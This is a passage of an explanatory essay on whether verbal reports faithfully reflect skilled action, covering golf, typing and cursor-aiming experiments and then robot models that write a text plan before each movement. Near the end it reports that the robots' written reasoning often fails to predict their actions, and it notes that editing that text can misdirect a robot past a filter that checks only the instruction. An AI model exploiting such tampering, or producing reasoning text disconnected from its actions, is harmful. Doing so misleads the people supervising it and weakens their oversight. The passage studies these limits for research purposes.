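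It is less clear how a description could spoil a stroke. Recalling facts might temporarily suppress the procedural memory that guides the movement, or break up the stored routine. Or the golfer might keep attending to what she has just described and monitor it during the next putt, in which case the harm would still come from explicit monitoring.

Chauvel and colleagues looked for the effect in 80 people who had never played golf. Half started 25 centimetres from the hole and moved back to 100, making few errors. The other half started at 225 centimetres and moved in to 150, missing about half their putts. Earlier work suggested that frequent errors make learners try out explicit ideas about how to putt, while learners who make few errors rely more on procedural knowledge. After 160 putts, half of each group spent three minutes writing about what they had attended to, while the others did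 word puzzles. Everyone then took 40 putts from 125 centimetres.

The clearer sign of harm from writing about the skill was among people who had made more errors. In that group, those who did puzzles went from 24.8 successful putts out of 40 to 30.5 at the new, easier distance, whereas those who wrote went from 26.3 to 28.8. Writing had no detectable effect on people who had made few errors, although they should have suffered most if describing a skill disrupts procedural memory. Chauvel and colleagues conclude that putting an experience into words distorts declarative knowledge and leaves procedural knowledge intact.

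Their data don't fully support that conclusion. In the high-error group, the participants who wrote started 1.5 putts ahead by chance, so their smaller improvement may partly reflect regression to the mean. When the researchers adjusted for distance and compared all 80 people, the overall negative effect of writing was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and it did not differ reliably between the two kinds of training. The study is evidence against the belief that beginners improve by describing what they did, but Flegal and Anderson's result still lacks a well-supported explanation.

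### Skilled golfers who think aloud

Talking does not always make putting worse. Arsal and colleagues asked 26 skilled golfers, with an average handicap of 4, and 26 weaker ones, with an average of 23, to say their thoughts aloud as they putted, without explaining or justifying them. The golfers putted from about one or two metres and stayed silent on one trial in five for comparison. Thinking aloud made no significant difference to how many putts went in, but it slowed the golfers from about 18 seconds a putt to about 22.

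The skilled golfers voiced more thoughts about the task than the less skilled golfers, about six per putt against four. If skill simply replaced thought with automatic movement, they should have voiced fewer. They also voiced more thoughts on longer putts and on the first putt from a new place, when there was more to work out. Most of the difference between the groups was in thoughts about matters such as distance and the path of the ball, which the skilled golfers voiced about twice as often. Both groups averaged less than one thought per putt about body position and movement, with no significant difference between them.

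This conflicts with Beilock and Carr's results less than Arsal and colleagues suggest. Arsal's golfers spoke mainly during the many seconds of preparation, and the skilled ones added mostly planning. Beilock and Carr's golfers had taken 70 putts from one spot and had little left to plan. Both findings fit an expert who thinks hard about where to send the ball and very little about how to move her wrists. In Beilock and Carr's second experiment, several experienced golfers recalled adjusting to the "fast green". That could well be a faithful reason for a gentler stroke, and an experimenter could test it by changing the carpet that served as the green.

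Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain proposed a division of this kind in a 2016 paper that Arsal and colleagues summarise. They argue that experts use more cognitive control for strategy and less for the mechanics of movement, which involve relatively stable relations. In driving a car, for instance, braking may stay much the same from one trip to the next, while traffic keeps presenting new problems. But they think experts keep some control of the mechanics. In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, they argue that attention can move very quickly between levels, adjusting anything from a plan to a fine detail of the movement. The evidence is good for planning but thinner for fine details, because Toner and Moran's golfers showed that they could alter a stroke deliberately, not that they normally control it that way.

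### Whether experts act for reasons

Philosophers disagree about how much thought skilled action involves. Hubert Dreyfus held that experts respond directly to a situation without consulting reasons. Christensen and colleagues note that in the theory he developed with his brother Stuart, as in Fitts and Posner's stages, learning ends in intuitive responses that higher cognition does not mediate. Dreyfus thought that asking experts for their rules makes them fall back on rules they learned as beginners and no longer use. Such an answer would be plausible but unfaithful, like the air traffic controller's account of looking at Hold Level 1. One of Dreyfus's favourite examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a Yankees second baseman who began to make bad throws on simple plays to first base when he had time to think.

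Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often perform well while thinking about what they are doing, including how they move. *Perils of Automaticity*, by Toner, Montero and Moran, describes the standard view she opposes, that automatic movement frees a performer to attend to strategy and that conscious attention to the movement disrupts it. Cases like Knoblauch's are weak evidence against her. They show that some thoughts harm some performers, but a player who has started missing easy throws has good reason to worry about them, so the thinking may be partly a result of the misses.

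Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argued in 2013 that motor skill depends on knowledge of facts. A skilled person knows what to do to begin an activity and what to do next as circumstances change. Practice also gives her what they call motor acuity, a precision of movement that is not knowledge. They apply this to the amnesic patient Henry Molaison, who got better at tracing a shape in a mirror although he could not remember doing it before. He still needed someone to tell him the task at each session. On their reading, his acuity had improved, but he lacked part of the skill.

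Stanley and Krakauer disagree with Dreyfus partly about which parts of an action belong to the skill. They differ most over choices such as how hard to hit the ball, which fall between the golfer's aim and the control of her muscles. Dreyfus would not have denied that she can report wanting to hole the putt, and Stanley and Krakauer do not claim that anyone can state how her muscles achieve their precision. The think-aloud evidence favours the view that thought has a role in choices like how hard to hit, at least when the player has several seconds to prepare. It does not settle the matter for a tennis player returning a serve. A player who acts on a fact may also fail to report it faithfully, because she may know several relevant facts and name the wrong one.

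### Which of these costs a machine would share

These experiments all tested people, not machines. Talking and self-monitoring seem to worsen people's performance because words and movement draw on the same limited attention and memory. A network would have a similar problem only if its designers made text and movement compete for time or capacity.

A VLA that has to finish a sentence before it can move will be late, unless another part of it keeps control in the meantime. The golfers who thought aloud could take four more seconds because the ball was stationary. The effect on capacity is harder to predict. If one network of fixed size has to learn both writing and moving, training on one might make it worse at the other, although the text might also teach it something useful about the scene. Engineers can find out by comparing it with the same network trained without the text. A separate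 model that explains recorded movements afterwards would not use the controller's time or capacity, but it would be guessing from outside, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

Verbal overshadowing has no direct counterpart in a network whose weights stay fixed while it runs, because writing about a grasp for five minutes would leave the stored skill unchanged. The description could still affect the next grasp if it remained in the network's input, and further training on such descriptions could change the skill itself. Engineers can delete the text or restore an earlier copy of the weights, which was not possible with Flegal and Anderson's golfers.

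A more realistic danger is that having to explain each step would break a routine into pieces. A robot that had to write a sentence before every small adjustment might move like a golfer thinking about each part of her stroke. But writing a sentence about which object to pick up need not interfere with the robot's grip. A manufacturer who wanted to excuse a robot from giving reasons by arguing that explanation ruins skill would have to show that it does so in that robot.

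If a robot can explain itself without moving any worse, its text may have no connection with the movement. Worse movement would not prove the stated reasons true either, since saying "stop" made the golfers putt worse but was not the reason for any of their putts.

When experienced golfers used a bent putter, they had to pay attention to their strokes, and afterwards they could recall more of what they had done. A network may lack this advantage. A robot with a bent gripper might give the same explanation it gave when the gripper was straight, unless its designers had trained it to detect and report the difference.

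## Typing and aiming: the plan can be reported, the execution cannot

People's reports about typing and aiming are easier to check than golfers' reports about a putt, because a keyboard records every keystroke and a tablet records where the hand goes. Experimenters can also change what appears on the screen, so that the result a person sees differs from the one she produced.

A typist copying text at 72 words a minute takes just under a second per word and about 170 milliseconds per keystroke, counting five characters to a word. If Ericsson and Simon are right that people remember their own thinking only coarsely, she can report roughly what she typed but very little about how her fingers typed it.

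### The two loops of typing

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump describe skilled typing as two nested loops. The outer loop reads or composes the text and passes on one word at a time. The inner loop turns the word into letters and the letters into finger movements. The outer loop detects errors by comparing the intended word with what appears on the screen, while the inner loop relies on the feel of the fingers and keys. The typist has to think of the word, but not of its letters or the fingers that will type them.

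In 2009 Logan and Crump tested how well the outer loop can follow the inner one. They showed skilled typists a word with a cue to type only the letters that belong to one hand. For "paper" and a left-hand cue, the correct response was a, e and r. The cues made typing much slower and less accurate, even when every letter belonged to the cued hand, as in "great". Performance did not suffer in this way when colours marked which letters to type, so the difficulty was not simply in typing some letters and skipping others. Logan and Crump concluded that typists do not normally keep track of which hand types what. To obey the cue, they had to watch their keystrokes and slow down enough to stop the wrong ones.

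In 2010 they altered the screen. Skilled typists typed single words while a program secretly corrected some of their mistakes and put mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. Typists usually slow down just after hitting a wrong key. The researchers could therefore compare two signs that a typist had detected an error: what she said, and how fast she typed next. In the first of three experiments they asked about performance only at the end, and in the second they asked after every word. This is the general pattern of the results:

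| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What she usually reported | Her typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Correct | No slowing |
| Mistake | Mistake | Error | Slower |
| Mistake | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Correct word | Mistake | Error | No slowing |

In their reports, typists took the blame for mistakes that had been added on the screen and the credit for mistyped words that had been corrected there. Their typing speed still depended on what they had actually typed.

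Suppose a typist hits a wrong key, sees the corrected word and slows down. She believes she typed it correctly, so she could not give the real reason for slowing down if someone asked. She could offer a plausible one, such as that the next word was harder.

The way the researchers asked may have made the typists' reports less accurate. Typists could answer only "correct" or "error", so they couldn't report a suspicion that the program had changed the word. They could also reasonably have thought the question was about the word on the screen rather than their own typing. In the last experiment, Logan and Crump told typists what the program was doing and added two answers, one for errors the program had inserted and one for errors it had corrected. Typists could then distinguish inserted errors from their own fairly well, but they still tended to take credit for words the program had corrected.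 Their fingers still slowed only after errors they had actually made.

So typists do have some conscious access to their keystrokes, at least when a question prompts them to use it. Catchers gained much less from better questions. It is less clear why the extra answers helped with inserted mistakes but not with corrected ones. Perhaps a misspelt word gives a typist a reason to wonder what her fingers did, whereas a correct word does not. If so, people may often miss their own errors when the result looks right, even if they are quite good at recognizing that an error was not theirs.

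### What typists know about the keyboard

In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) asked skilled typists to fill in a blank keyboard on paper. The typists put about 15 of the 26 letters (57 per cent) in the right place, while random guessing would have got about one right. They were 79 per cent accurate when asked about one key at a time, and 94 per cent accurate in ordinary typing. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010) found that typists are also poor at judging the distances and angles between keys. A typist who puts B in the wrong place on paper still hits B when she types, so her answer cannot describe what guides her finger.

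Anderson's account of skill implies that typists once knew the positions of the keys as facts, but Logan thinks they never did. Vanderbilt University (2013) describes an experiment in which 24 skilled QWERTY typists learned the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the letters in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, about as many as on a QWERTY one. Logan concluded that people cannot know much about what their fingers do because they never consciously learn it.

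The experiment does not quite show that. A learner can look for a key when she needs it and forget its position a moment later, so she may have been conscious of every position at some time without ever being able to recall them all. But the typists had not used Dvorak for long, so years of practice cannot explain why they could not describe the layout.

### Aiming with a rotated cursor

Researchers who study reaching can measure, in degrees, how much of a movement a person's verbal report explains. In the usual task, a screen hides the participant's hand and a cursor shows where it has gone. She moves the cursor from the centre of a ring to a target on it. After some practice, the researchers rotate the cursor's path, often by 45 degrees anticlockwise. If the target is at twelve o'clock and she reaches straight for it, the cursor goes to half past ten. To hit the target, she has to move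 her hand towards half past one.

People learn to compensate for the rotation even if nobody tells them about it. When the program restores the normal cursor, they miss in the opposite direction for a while. Someone who had only been using a deliberate strategy could stop at once, so this aftereffect suggests that practice has changed how an intended direction becomes a movement. Researchers call the change implicit adaptation because it happens without the person's intention or awareness.

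*An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) put this adaptation in conflict with a deliberate strategy. Participants controlled a cursor by moving the wrist. One group made two movements with the rotation switched on and missed by about 45 degrees each time. The researchers then explained the rotation and how to cancel it by aiming at the neighbouring target, 45 degrees clockwise. Errors immediately fell almost to zero. But as the participants continued, the cursor drifted towards the neighbouring target, missing the real one by more and more.

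The direction of the drift helps to explain it. On Mazzoni and Krakauer's account, the brain predicts that the cursor will go where the person aims. These participants aimed at the neighbouring target and saw the cursor land 45 degrees anticlockwise of it, on the target they wanted to hit. Adaptation reduced the mismatch between the prediction and the result by turning the hand further clockwise than they intended, which moved the cursor towards the neighbouring target and away from the one they wanted to hit.

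In interviews afterwards, all the participants said they had been frustrated at getting worse despite the strategy. None knew that they had been getting more accurate at the neighbouring target. Earlier, with the rotation still on, the researchers had told them to drop the strategy and aim at the real target. They missed by 19 degrees instead of 45, so adaptation had already made up for more than half of the rotation. In a control condition, the same people aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation and showed no aftereffect when they went back to normal, so deliberately aiming to one side does not produce one.

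Mazzoni and Krakauer also had a reply to Shanks and St. John's worry about insensitive questions. They argued that people were surprised to miss the real target, and would not have been if they had knowingly been bringing the cursor closer to the neighbouring one. This reply is stronger than most such experiments allow, because it relies on what people failed to expect as well as what they failed to say.

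The title's claim that the implicit plan "overrides" the strategy is rather strong. *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task* (Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry, 2014) points out that in a longer experiment in 2011, the drift reversed after about 100 trials and the cursor returned to the target. People could see that they were missing and could change their aim, even if they did not know why they had to.

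A participant in the 2006 experiment might have said, "I aimed at the next target because the cursor goes off to the left." That is a faithful reason for her aim, since she would have aimed straight at the real target if the researchers had not told her about the rotation. But it does not explain the extra degrees that made her miss.

### Splitting a movement into stated aim and the rest

Taylor and colleagues measured the extra degrees by asking people to state their aim before each reach. They surrounded the target with 63 numbered marks, 5.625 degrees apart, and, without mentioning the rotation, asked people which number they planned to reach towards to make the cursor hit the target. Over 320 reaches, the stated aims varied widely at first and then changed by smaller amounts, and people were more likely to choose a new aim after a miss than after a hit. The unreported part of the correction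 grew slowly and steadily.

The researchers found the unreported part by subtraction. Measure all angles clockwise from the target, and write *e* for the stated aim and *i* for the unreported adaptation. With a rotation of 45 degrees anticlockwise, the method assumes that

hand angle = e + i

cursor angle = e + i − 45

cursor angle − aim = i − 45

*Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement* (Day, Roemmich and colleagues, 2016) gives averages for a group that had learned to hit the target. Their hands went 45.04 degrees to the side, while their stated aim was 23.56 degrees. The 21.48-degree difference is the unreported adaptation. A participant in this group who says "I aimed about 24 degrees to the right" may be describing her aim correctly, but that aim accounts for only a little over half of the angle her hand moved.

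The same equations show why Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants drifted. The figures in this table are rounded, and the 15 degrees of adaptation in the middle row is an illustrative value.

| Situation | Stated aim | Unreported adaptation | Hand | Cursor relative to target | Cursor relative to aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to aim 45° away, first reach | 45° | 0° | 45° | 0° | −45° |
| Same aim, after some adaptation | 45° | 15° | 60° | 15° | −30° |
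| Day and colleagues' group, after practice | 24° | 21° | 45° | 0° | −24° |

In the last row the cursor hits the target but lands 24 degrees from where the person aimed. If that mismatch drives adaptation, adaptation will continue after the errors have gone, and the person will have to keep adjusting their aim to stay on target. Taylor and colleagues think their participants were doing this.

How much of the correction people could report also depended on what they could see. By the end of training, the unreported part had grown to about 34 degrees when the cursor was visible throughout each reach, compared with about 26 degrees when the cursor appeared only at the end. The task and the rotation were the same, so the share of a movement that someone can explain can vary even within one skill.

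To check the subtraction, Taylor and colleagues removed the cursor and told everyone to aim straight at the target. Participants who had been reporting their aims still reached 22 to 26 degrees to the side, about 5 degrees less than the subtraction implied. The researchers attribute most of the gap to forgetting, because adaptation fades quickly and participants had waited about 40 seconds for the new instruction. The two measures were only modestly correlated across individuals (r = 0.36), so the method gives a better estimate for a group than for any one person.

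The stated aim persisted despite practice. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, had 12 people practise for an hour a day over five days. Their stated aim went from 28.1 degrees on the first day to 30.7 on the fifth, while unreported adaptation went from 16.7 degrees to 13.9. If practice always worked as it did for Taatgen and Lee's simulated air traffic controller, the stated aim should have shrunk. But five hours is very little compared with the time most typists have spent at a keyboard, and individuals differed greatly by the last day.

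### Do the two parts add up?

The subtraction works only if aim and adaptation add up to the whole correction. In *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, ‘t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 30-degree rotation. They had 24 people set an arrow before each training reach to show where they would aim. They measured adaptation separately, by hiding the cursor and telling people not to use any strategy. On average, people corrected by 26.0 degrees in training. Their stated aim was 3.7 degrees and their adaptation was 11.2, which leaves about 11 degrees that neither measure explains.

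Their main test, however, compared people with one another. If everyone makes the same total correction, someone who aims one degree further should adapt by one degree less, which gives a slope of −1. The actual slope was about −0.2, and the data were compatible with no relationship. They also reanalysed 24 groups from other experiments that had measured aiming and adaptation independently, and none had the predicted slope.

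Liddy (2025), in *Mistaking covariance for combination in sensorimotor adaptation*, objects that such slopes do not test whether the parts add up. For example, one person might aim 10 degrees to the side and adapt by 15, for a total correction of 25, while another aims 20 and adapts by 10, for a total of 30. The parts add up for both people, but the slope is −0.5 because the second person aims 10 degrees further and adapts by only 5 degrees less. A slope of −1 would be expected only if everyone's total correction were the same.

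Chen and Taylor (2026), in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, therefore tested directly in 58 people whether deliberate correction and adaptation add up to the total correction. They estimated the deliberate part by hiding the cursor and asking people sometimes to use their strategy and sometimes to drop it, and they used the aftereffect to measure adaptation. In the group that reported their aims, the total correction was 43.8 degrees, with 26.2 from the deliberate part and 13.2 from adaptation. In the group that did not, the total was 44.0 degrees, with 23.2 from the deliberate part and 13.5 from adaptation. The parts fell short of the total by 4.4 and 7.3 degrees, and both gaps were statistically significant. Even so, people with larger deliberate corrections adapted less, so the two do seem to compensate for each other.

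Measured adaptation depends on where and when researchers test it. It is strongest near the direction in which someone has been aiming, weaker if she then reaches straight for the target, and fades while she waits. These effects may account for some of the missing degrees, but when Chen and Taylor varied both the location and the delay, neither explained the gap. They suggest that people may have misunderstood the instructions, other kinds of learning may contribute, or the parts may interact in more complicated ways.

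One theory of how they affect each other is in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, by Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022). If adaptation responds to the gap between cursor and aim, a deliberate strategy should leave it unchanged. If it responds to the gap between cursor and target, a strategy that closes this gap leaves less error for adaptation to correct. Let *r* be the size of the rotation and *p* a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how strongly a person adapts. After long practice, the two theories predict:

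independent parts: i = p × r

competing parts: i = p × (r − e)

Albert and colleagues applied these equations to an earlier experiment with rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees. Adaptation was about 10 degrees in every case. That contradicts the independent version, which predicts three times as much adaptation for the largest rotation as for the smallest. The competing version fits because people's deliberate aim increased by almost as much as the rotation did, so r − e hardly changed. Albert and colleagues accept that the mismatch between cursor and aim also matters when people have visual marks to aim at, as Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants did.

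Chen and Taylor object that Albert and colleagues calculated the aim by subtracting the other part from the total correction, which can make the two parts seem related when they are not. Albert and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated their predictions using the total correction instead of the calculated aim, with nearly identical results. But their equations describe how the size of each part depends on the other, not whether a person's stated aim is accurate.

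Chen and Taylor imagine a participant who says she is aiming 35 degrees to the side but, when told to stop, can remove only 30 degrees of the correction. She includes the other 5 degrees in the strategy she describes, but she cannot control them and may not know it. A stated aim is therefore good evidence of roughly where someone means to go, but subtracting it from the movement does not give an exact measure of everything else.

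### Does asking for the aim change the learning?

Taylor and colleagues' participants learned faster at first if they had to state their aim. In the first eight reaches with the rotation, they corrected by about 11 or 12 degrees, compared with 5 to 7 degrees for people who did not report. Aftereffects were slightly smaller in the reporting groups, but the difference was not reliable. People who reported also took about twice as long to start moving (1.24 seconds compared with 0.59), and they had numbered marks around the target to suggest other places to aim.

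Some of the apparent benefit of putting an aim into words may come from the extra time it takes. In *Prolonged response time helps eliminate residual errors in visuomotor adaptation*, a group of 18 people who reported their aims ended up correcting for the whole 45 degrees. As the title indicates, giving people longer to respond can help remove the last errors.

Asking people where they will aim can also suggest a strategy to them. 't Hart and colleagues found that setting the arrow seemed to have the same effect as an explanation of the rotation for 9 of the 24 people in their aiming group, while the other 15 behaved like people who had received no explanation. A question such as "Where will you aim?" implies that it might be sensible to aim somewhere other than the target, and some people apparently inferred this. For this reason, the brain-imaging study *Distinct patterns of connectivity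 with the motor cortex reflect different components* (2024) held its 16 report trials after learning had finished.

Chen and Taylor, by contrast, found that asking people to report their aims had little effect on the outcome. By the end of training, those who reported their aims corrected by 43.8 degrees and those who did not by 43.2. Asking probably matters most early on, before people have worked out that they need to aim elsewhere. After that, the question gives them less new information.

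### Aims that people do not know they have

These experiments treat choosing a direction as conscious and carrying it out as unconscious. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that people also choose part of their aim without knowing it, which they call "implicit aiming".

To study it, the researchers first had to suppress ordinary adaptation, so they showed the cursor only 1.5 seconds after each movement. Earlier work had found that this delay almost eliminates adaptation. They then increased the rotation by half a degree per trial, up to 70 degrees, and later reduced it to 25. At three points they removed the cursor and told participants to move directly to the target, but participants' hands still went 10 to 14 degrees to the side. The same people had been able to drop their strategy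 almost completely after practising earlier with a sudden 70-degree rotation, so they understood the instruction.

Wang and colleagues think the difference depends on what people blame for their errors. People can easily tell that the program caused a sudden 70-degree rotation. When the rotation changes gradually, they may attribute some of the error to their own hand drifting, and keep correcting for that part after the researchers tell them to stop compensating for the program. In a second experiment, one group was told in advance how the rotation would change, while another was told only that people's movements tend to become biased when they cannot see their hand. The group that knew about the rotation had smaller aftereffects than people in the first experiment, and the group that expected a bias had larger ones. Both groups experienced the same rotation, so their beliefs about the cause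 of their errors affected how they moved.

This correction may not have been wholly unconscious. Someone who believes her hand drifts to the left might deliberately reach a little to the right and still think of this as moving directly to the target. The third experiment gave people too little time to work out such an aim, because the target appeared only 250 milliseconds before they had to move. Even so, people learned a rotation faster the second time they met it, provided the delayed cursor showed the real result of their movement. Ordinary adaptation becomes weaker on a second exposure, so this learning seems to be a different process.

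If Wang and colleagues are right, a person's stated aim can leave out part of her choice of direction, as well as the movement that carries it out. She could sincerely say that she was aiming straight at the target when her choice included a 10-degree correction for a fault her hand did not have.

### Where the reports stop

Typists can report the word they mean to type, and people aiming a movement can report, at least roughly, the direction they mean to move. These reports can be faithful reasons, since a typist with a different word in mind would have pressed different keys. But when people report their aim, they leave out the adaptation that changes the movement. And typists asked whether they made a mistake often give a definite answer that is wrong, because they mostly judge their keystrokes by what appears on the screen.

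People can also report a plan accurately while their movements drift further from it. Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants followed the strategy they described, but their errors grew the longer they followed it. Asking them to explain their aim more fully would not have revealed the cause. The researchers found it by comparing where the hand went with where the person had meant to send it. A humanoid robot that uses a slow layer to interpret language and a fast one to move its joints could have the same problem.

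## Tabletop robots that write a plan before each movement

Some robot arms write a plan as text before each movement, and an experimenter can delete, scramble or rewrite that text before the network computes the movement. This directly tests whether the robot's words affect what it does. Researchers can ask a person where she is aiming and compare her answer with where her hand goes, but they cannot swap her plan for another just before she moves. Most of the robot experiments use simulated arms doing simple jobs at a table.

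### Where the words come from

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design these robots use. The researchers started with OpenVLA, a VLA that goes straight from a camera image and an instruction to a movement, and trained it to write several things first: a rephrasing of the task, a plan, the current step of the plan, a short command such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image, and the names and positions of the objects. The output became about fifty times longer, but the robot's success rate rose by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from the training data.

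The people who recorded the training demonstrations steered the arm by remote control and did not write down their reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues generated the text afterwards. A program worked out which way the arm moved over the next four time steps and chose a matching phrase from a stock of 729. The language model Gemini then received the instruction, a scene description and these phrases. It wrote a plan that fitted them, with a brief explanation of each movement.

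The reasons in the training data are therefore guesses by an outside observer who already knew what the person had done. They resemble the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. A network trained to imitate these guesses learns to write plausible reasons, but those reasons are faithful only if the network also learns to use them when it moves.

An early test suggested that the text a robot writes before moving has some effect on how its arm moves. A person gave feedback once during each attempt, and the researchers rewrote the robot's text to match. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32 to 80 per cent. But a correction also gives the robot information it lacked, so the result is weaker evidence about text the robot writes without help.

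### From a picture to seventy numbers

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a later robot model of the same kind, which has 2.9 billion parameters. If the instruction is to turn on a stove, it works like this:

1. The network receives the instruction and a camera image of the table.
2. It writes a short text, one word or part of a word at a time. Each addition depends on the image, the instruction and the text so far. The text says what is on the table and roughly where, and ends with the next step, such as "Turn the knob on the stove."
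3. Software adds 70 empty slots after the text, enough for ten actions of seven numbers each. Six of the numbers move and rotate the gripper, and the seventh opens or closes it.
4. The network fills all 70 slots at once. Every slot can draw on the image, the instruction, the text and the other slots. Each number takes one of 2,048 values between −1 and 1.
5. The arm carries out the ten actions, and the network starts again with a new image.

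Each short text thus accompanies 70 numbers, and the robot's designers deliberately kept the text general. When they asked a language model to write the training examples, they limited it to 50 words per image and told it not to use numbers when stating the next step. They later checked samples of the text and counted a sample as a failure if it read like a transcript of low-level movements. Even a perfectly faithful text could not explain why the gripper turned by a particular amount.

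In training, the network first imitates demonstrations with text attached, then practises in simulation by trial and error. In the second stage, it receives a reward for completing the task and a small extra reward for formatting its text correctly. The reward does not depend on what the text means, so a false sentence that helps the robot succeed brings as much reward as a true one.

### Deleting and scrambling the text

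Yin and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time with its own text and 96.5 per cent when they replaced the text with blanks. With random text, success fell to 85.1 per cent.

They suggest this happens because the network uses the text when there is some, and otherwise relies on what it has learned about acting from the image. If so, the text does influence the robot, but on an ordinary task the image and the text support the same action, so the robot would usually have succeeded without writing anything. Success rates are a coarse measure, though, because the arm could take a different path and still finish the job.

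Yin and colleagues also argue that trial and error is what makes the text matter. They call the text "fake reasoning" when the network has only imitated demonstrations. Their main evidence comes from a test that restricted the arm's joints, so that the same plan required a different movement. The imitation-only version lost 32.0 points, about as much as an older model that writes no text, while the version with both stages of training lost only 24.4. However, they also blanked out the text in this test, and those results don't support the claim very well:

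| Training | Success with text | Success with text blanked | Cost of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.8% | 60.5% | 4.3 points |
| Imitation, then trial and error | 72.6% | 68.8% | 3.8 points |

Without the text, performance fell slightly more in the imitation-only version than in the version also trained by trial and error. Trial and error made the robot better at coping with restricted joints, with or without the text.

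Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, looked at the movement itself instead of whether the task succeeded. They used a robot of Zawalski and colleagues' type, which writes its text in a fixed series of steps. They interrupted it after *i* steps and forced it to act immediately. If *A* is the action it would have taken after finishing the text and *Aᵢ* the action it took when interrupted, their score is

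AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This score adds up the differences between the corresponding numbers in the two actions. A large score means that the rest of the text changes the action considerably, while a score near zero means that the robot would do much the same without it.

The score was notably low when the robot had written no reasoning, so its first choice of action was already close to its final one. Duan and colleagues think this is because the network began as OpenVLA, which never had to write before moving. Higher scores at other points are harder to interpret. The network always finished its text during training, so some of the difference could come from how unfamiliar a half-written text was. The score also measures only how much the action changed, not whether the change fit the written reasoning.

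They mainly wanted to make the robot faster. The original design took about five seconds per step on one graphics card. In a large set of robot recordings with reasoning text, the plan changed by only 8.4 per cent on average from one step to the next, so they let the robot reuse old text. Their fastest version acts on stored text while the network is still writing the update, which cuts the time to about 0.7 seconds per step. By their measure, its actions generally depend less on the text. Someone reading along would also see reasons written about a slightly earlier scene.

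### When the instruction and the text disagree

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh and colleagues used DeepThinkVLA to find out what happens when the instruction names one object and the robot's text names another. A program replaced object names with others from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The robot attempted ten tasks, 60 times each, under four conditions:

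| Instruction | Text the robot acted on | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Its own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | The text it writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between the two conditions with a wrong instruction. Restoring the correct text raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved by 10 to 87 points. If the text had only restated what was in the image, replacing it would have made no difference. This is much better evidence than agreement between words and movement, because changing the text changed the robot's behaviour.

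Success was still 38.0 points lower than when everything was correct, whereas the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The instruction reaches the part of the network that computes the action both directly and through the text, so a wrong instruction can still do harm when the text is right. The conflict between the two may also lower success. The researchers did not test a wrong instruction with blank text, so it is unclear how much of the 47.8 points came from adding correct words and how much from removing wrong ones.

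Wrong text can also misdirect a robot that has the right instruction. Swapping the object names only in the text lowered performance by 20.8 points. In one run, the plan in the altered text was to turn the knob on the cream cheese. The arm handled other objects until time ran out and never touched the stove. In five runs of this task that the researchers examined closely, the robot failed in the two where the substitute object was on the table and succeeded in the three where it was not. Most of the possible substitutes were absent from the scene, so wrong text might do more damage if it always named something within reach.

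The successes in this condition are also a problem for someone supervising the robot. In about three-quarters of the runs, the robot followed the instruction even though its text named the wrong objects, so anyone relying on the text would have predicted the wrong action. The researchers had altered that text, and the robot may seldom write anything so wrong by itself, but the text clearly does not determine what the robot will do.

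Other robots may rely more on the text they write. Trinh and colleagues cite *TRAP* (2026), which paired a robot model's text for one task with an instruction for another. The model, GraspVLA, did the task in its text 94 per cent of the time and never did the task in the instruction. Driving models might differ again, since the reason for a manoeuvre is often visible on the road ahead.

### Why the text matters more on some tasks

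The ten tasks in this experiment all take place in one scene with the same objects, so the robot cannot tell from the image whether to turn on the stove or open a drawer and must rely on language. In an earlier round of tests, swapping names in the text lowered scores by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on LIBERO's three other groups of tasks.

In one of the other groups, the robot always puts an object in a basket, and language is meant to specify which one. But each task has its own scene, so a network could learn which object to fetch by recognising the scene, which would explain why wrong words did so little harm. A real kitchen is more like the ten-task experiment, because people do many different jobs at the same counter. A kitchen robot's text might therefore matter more than most benchmark scores suggest.

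All these edits changed which object the text named, so they didn't test whether the text controls how hard the gripper squeezes, how fast the arm moves or what path it takes. The researchers had earlier tried other changes, such as reversing direction words, but swapping object names hurt performance the most.

One of their technical checks gives a hint about finer control. They fed the text the robot had just written back to it unchanged, using the same method as for edited text, which also duplicates the markers around the text. The numbers in the first action changed by up to 0.024, when the largest number for moving the gripper was 0.092. The movement was noticeably different even though the words were identical, but they checked only one action in one scene.

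If DeepThinkVLA wrote "I am reaching for the stove because the task is to turn it on", the evidence suggests that this reason could be at least partly faithful. There is no comparable evidence that "I am lowering the gripper slowly because the knob is small" would be faithful.

The experiment also shows a risk in letting people correct a robot by editing its text. Anyone who can edit the text can also use it to misdirect the robot, and a filter that checks only the user's instruction will not detect the change.

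### Choosing movements that fit the plan

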